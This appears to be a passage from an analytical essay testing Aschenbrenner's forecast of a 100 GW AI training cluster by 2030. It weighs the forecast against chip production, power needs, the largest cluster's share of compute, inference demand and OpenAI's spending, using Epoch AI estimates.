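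A cluster that used the full 100 GW would need about 450 million H100-equivalents of computing chips. Manufacturers could supply them if their output kept growing 3.3-fold a year, but the world would then have nearly 8 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. At 0.22 kW each, those would need about 1,700 GW, more than three times the average output of all US power plants. Growth in chip production will have to slow long before then, because customers won't buy chips they can't power.

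Aschenbrenner's projection also assumes that the largest cluster's share of all AI will grow about fivefold between 2026 and 2030, to roughly 20%. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, when New Carlisle, the largest site, had about 470,000, or 3%. Colossus 2 probably had about 4% in mid-2026. The largest site and the world total have both been growing 3.3-fold a year, so there is little sign that the share is rising as he projected. At a 4% share, a 100 GW cluster would require 2,500 GW of AI worldwide. Even if all AI used the 485 GW he projected for 2030, a cluster with a 4% share would have about 19 GW.

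Ownership of AI computing is becoming somewhat more concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But these companies compete with one another, rent out much of their capacity, and spread it over dozens of sites.

### Inference takes many of the same chips

AI companies also need chips for inference, which means answering their users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025. Research includes many small experiments as well as the final training runs, and in 2024 the experiments used most of the research computing. Aschenbrenner also saw inference and training competing for chips at Meta, which used only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s in its largest training clusters.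 He expected inference to eventually take a large majority of all chips.

That expectation fits poorly with a training cluster that uses a fifth of the world's AI power. A company that used half its computing for inference and put all the rest into one training cluster would need 200 GW in total for that cluster to reach 100 GW. It could use the same chips for both, serving customers most of the year and training in between, but it would lose a month of revenue for every month of training.

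A company would reach 100 GW soonest if its whole fleet counted as its cluster. OpenAI's computing grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If it kept tripling every year, which is almost exactly the rate in the essay, the fleet would reach 100 GW in the middle of 2029. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026, enough to pay for roughly 6 GW at Epoch AI's figure for the annual cost per gigawatt, so the tripling could well continue for another year. Running 100 GW would cost about $850 billion a year, 17 times that budget.
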